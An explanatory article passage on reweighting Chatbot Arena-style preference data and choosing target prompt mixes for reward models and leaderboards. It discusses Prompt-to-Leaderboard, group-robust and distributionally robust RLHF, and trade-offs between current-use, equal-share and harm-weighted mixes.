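A developer who has examples of the intended use can avoid drawing topics. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) use a small target dataset to learn a separate weight for each training comparison. They first train a reward model with all weights equal, measure its loss on the target data, and calculate how that loss would change if each training comparison counted slightly more. They then raise the weights of comparisons that would lower the loss, reduce the other weights, and repeat.

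The researchers, several of whom work at Arena, trained a small reward model on 155,577 Arena votes. Their main target was a set of 6,796 comparisons on science, math and coding, with another 6,796 held out for testing. The learned weights reduced the loss on the test set by 15%, to 0.578. The best method that selected comparisons instead of weighting them reached a loss of 0.619.

These figures imply a loss of about 0.68 without weights. A model that gave every reply the same score would get 0.69, so ordinary training on Arena votes had produced scores that were hardly more useful than that on this test. (A reward model can have a high loss and still choose fairly well if it is too confident when it is wrong.)

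The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the mix of prompts. Qualified raters or automatic checks supplied the target labels, so the method could also lower the weight of careless votes, or of votes by people whose preferences differed from the raters'. That helps a developer, but it makes the experiment weak evidence about the effect of prompts alone. The method also needs thousands of labelled comparisons from the target, which many projects don't have. Driss and colleagues also learned a rule that computes a weight from a comparison's embedding, so a project can weight new votes without repeating the whole procedure.

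### A leaderboard for each prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard needs only prompts from the target, without replies or votes. An ordinary leaderboard gives each model m a single score ξₘ. Frick and colleagues, a group that includes Chatbot Arena's operators, trained a language model to read a prompt x and produce a score for every model on that prompt:

P(m beats m′ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(ξₘ′(x) − ξₘ(x)))

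"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" trains a model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 language models. Unlike a reward model, the trained model takes only the prompt as input. It learns from past votes which language models tend to do well on which kinds of prompt, so it can rank them on a new prompt before any of them has answered.

To rank models for a target mix of prompts, the method predicts each pair's win rate on every prompt in a sample from the target, averages those win rates, and fits one set of scores to the averages. This gives a different result from averaging the scores directly, because a win rate can't exceed 100%, which limits how much a large lead on one prompt can count. For example, if a model leads by 3 on one prompt and trails by 1 on another, its predicted win rates are 95% and 27%. They average 61%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.45, while the average of the two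 gaps is 1.

Frick and colleagues tested the method in four ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 41,507 held-out Arena votes | Predicted votes much better than the ordinary leaderboard |
| Rankings for math and for Chinese prompts | Came close to rankings from actual votes after 100 to 250 prompts |
| Choosing a model for each live Arena prompt | 1389 points, against 1364 for the best single model |
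| 1,000 LiveBench questions with checkable answers | Scored higher than any single model it could choose from |

In the first test, knowing the models' average scores, as on an ordinary leaderboard, improved predictions over a coin flip. Knowing the prompt as well added a further improvement several times as large.

The live test is the most convincing, because real visitors voted on the results. For nine days in January 2025, the site included a "router" that sent each prompt to whichever of 34 models had the highest predicted score. All four versions of the router beat the best single model. The top version led that model by 25 points, which means winning about 54% of battles against it. Luck may have helped, since a medium-sized version did better than the larger ones. In each model's weakest category, the router's lead grew to 51 points. No model improved during the test, so the gain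 must have come from matching models to prompts.

The second test matters most for correcting a skewed mix. An ordinary ranking for SQL needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, and at SQL's 0.6% rate, collecting them would take around a million votes in total. Prompt-to-Leaderboard can produce a SQL ranking from a few hundred prompts that a company already has, but it relies on its training on the 1.5 million votes, about 9,000 of which would be on SQL at the same rate. For a kind of prompt that Arena visitors never send, its scores would be extrapolations, with no votes on similar prompts to correct them.

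None of the four tests checks the predictions against the votes of a different group of users. The first three used Arena visitors, and LiveBench scores models against correct answers, not preferences. A law firm could enter its own prompts and get a ranking, but that ranking would predict how Arena visitors would have voted on a lawyer's questions.

### Training for the worst-off group

The methods so far need a target mix, or at least a sample from it. Group-robust training tries to do without one. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train a chatbot to minimise the largest of the groups' losses:

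minimise over the chatbot's parameters: max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ)

Each L is the average loss on one group's comparisons. The groups can be kinds of people, or topics such as math, physics and chemistry. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's losses are high. The advantage is that if every group's loss is at most 0.5, the loss on any mix of them is also at most 0.5, because an average can't exceed its largest value.

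Ramesh and colleagues warn that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. The length example is an extreme case. Any preference for length helps on one kind of prompt and hurts on the other, so the preference that minimises the larger loss is exactly zero. The reward model would then treat both groups equally, but only by giving every reply the same score, which is no use to either group.

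Recent experiments have had modest results. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) sorted comparisons into six groups and changed the groups' shares between training and testing. Group weighting alone raised accuracy on the worst group from 76.2% to 76.8% with one small model and left it at 83.4% with another. Adding protection against small changes in the prompts and labels raised the first model's figure to 81.7%. Changes *within* groups therefore seem to have mattered more than the groups' shares, even in a test designed around the shares. The experiment used preferences from artificial reward functions, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be with real users.

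Jian and Yang also prove a bound on the error in the learned parameters, which shrinks with the fourth root of the size of the smallest group. Halving the bound would take 16 times as many comparisons in that group. The real error may be much smaller than the bound, but the bound is consistent with the earlier point about effective sample size, that weighting can't make up for having little data from a group.

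A related method doesn't use groups. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prepare a reward model for any change in the mix up to a chosen size, which they call the radius. A radius of 0.2 lets the algorithm move up to 20% of the weight in each batch onto the comparisons with the highest losses. They trained on 400,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench:

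| Radius | Average accuracy | Reasoning | Harder chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 0.6 | 56.2% | 50.5% | 33.6% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

The best average is 0.6 points above ordinary training, and each figure has a standard error of about half a point. Scores rose on reasoning and fell on harder chat. Going from 80% coding to 20% is a change of 0.6 on this scale, and a reward model trained to withstand every change of that size lost 16 points. At a radius of 1 on the same scale, the algorithm can put all the weight in a batch on the comparison the model gets most wrong, which may often be mislabelled.

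The same idea worked better with DPO, which trains the chatbot directly. Accuracy on MT-bench comparisons rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at a radius of 0.4. Mandal and colleagues don't explain why the results differ so much between the two methods, so a developer would have to test several radii, ideally on prompts from the intended use.

Worst-group training has another weakness when people disagree more on some topics than on others. Votes between two good poems may be close to random, so the loss on poetry stays high whatever the model learns, and the algorithm keeps giving poetry more weight. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) address this in *AutoMixAlign*. They first train a specialist model for each task, then give priority to the tasks on which the general model is furthest behind its specialist. If the poetry specialist does no better than the general model, poetry gets no extra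 weight.

### Collecting some prompts freely and assigning others

All these methods work with the prompts a project already has. If it is still collecting, it can let people choose some of their prompts and assign topics for the rest. Existing datasets have used each part of such a design, though none has combined them all:

| Element | What it is for | Dataset that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Some free prompts and some on set themes | Shows what people ask and fills gaps | PRISM |
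| A record of the condition for each conversation | Lets others separate or reweight the two kinds | PRISM |
| Shared prompts that many people judge | Separates differences between people from differences between prompts | Community Alignment |
| A cap on copies of a prompt | Stops test questions and greetings from taking over | Chatbot Arena |
| A quota for each person | Stops a few busy people from supplying most prompts | PRISM |

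Assigning some of the topics can make the effective sample size much larger. Suppose the project in the first example lets people choose 5,000 prompts, 80% of which are about coding, and assigns casual topics for the other 5,000. It ends up with 4,000 coding comparisons and 6,000 casual ones. Coding makes up 20% of the app's prompts, so the coding comparisons get a weight of 0.5 and the casual ones 1.33. The effective sample size is then about 8,570, compared with 3,077 when people choose all 10,000 prompts.

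This calculation assumes that the casual questions people write on request are like the ones they ask unprompted, which may not be true. Someone told to ask about cooking may write a vague question about pasta, while someone with a burnt pan and guests arriving asks something more urgent. The project can check this assumption because it records whether each prompt was free or assigned. With 1,000 free and 5,000 assigned casual comparisons, a difference of about 3.5 percentage points between a model's win rates on the two sets would be distinguishable from chance. If there is such a difference, the project should rely on the free prompts for that topic and accept the lower precision.

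Shared prompts require a similar compromise. If ten people judge the same two replies and their votes have a correlation of 0.2, the figure used earlier, the ten votes provide about as much information about the models' average performance as 3.6 votes on separate prompts. So it makes sense to share only some of the prompts, as Meta's Community Alignment dataset does.

A cap on copies has to cover rewordings too, such as the 205 versions of the strawberry question that Jung and colleagues found in the 2025 Arena release. Comparing embeddings would catch more of them than matching identical text, but could merge questions that are only superficially similar. A project could also keep every copy and limit the group's total weight, which preserves the record of how often people ask the question.

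PRISM also links each rating to an anonymous profile of the participant, so researchers can weight people as well as prompts. They will often need to, since even PRISM's census-matched samples were somewhat skewed, and Kirk and colleagues correct only part of the difference. Weighting by both person and topic multiplies the weights, so the effective sample size can fall quickly.

### Which mix should be the target?

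Suppose 70% of an assistant's prompts are about writing, 25% about programming and 5% about medicine. Model A beats model B in 54% of comparisons on writing, 50% on programming and 40% on medicine. For the harm-weighted mix below, a bad programming answer does twice as much harm as a bad writing answer, and a bad medical answer does 20 times as much. The last column assumes 10,000 comparisons collected in the proportions of current use.

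| Target mix | Writing, programming, medicine | A's win rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current use | 70%, 25%, 5% | 52.3% | 10,000 |
| Equal shares | 33%, 33%, 33% | 48.0% | 3,540 |
| Weighted by harm | 32%, 23%, 45% | 46.7% | 2,230 |

Model A wins under current use and loses under the other two, although the votes are the same in every row.

Matching current use suits a company that wants to please as many of its users as possible. The company still has to decide whose use to count, since coding makes up about 26% of prompts on Chatbot Arena and 4% on ChatGPT. It also has to decide whether to count messages, conversations or people, because one evening of role-play can contain 200 messages. And current use partly reflects what chatbots already do well. People who got poor legal advice last year may have stopped asking for it, so a developer who follows current use has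 little reason to improve the advice.

Giving each topic an equal share protects people with unusual needs and helps a developer find weak spots. Arena-Hard uses roughly this approach. But the result depends on how the topics are divided. If someone splits programming into web design, databases and games, programming gets three shares instead of one, even though the prompts haven't changed.

Weighting by harm makes sense where a mistake could injure someone, but it requires an estimate of how bad each kind of mistake is. In the example, A and B would tie if a bad medical answer did 5.6 times as much harm as a bad writing answer, so a disagreement over that number could change the ranking. Votes are also a poor measure of harm, because a patient may prefer the more reassuring of two replies when they can't tell that it is wrong. To account for harm, a project would need experts to judge those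 replies, as well as a different mix of prompts.

Training for the worst-off group still requires deciding how to weight groups. It gives the most weight to whichever group the model performs worst for, however small, and someone has to define the groups.

Statistical analysis can show how much each choice reduces precision and whether it changes the answer, but it can't settle whether a thousand slightly better emails are worth one worse answer about a drug dose. The leaderboard tool that lets people set their own topic weights leaves that judgement to the user. A public leaderboard could publish its ranking under several target mixes, along with the shares used in each. If the same model comes first under all of them, people who disagree about the mix can still choose the same model.
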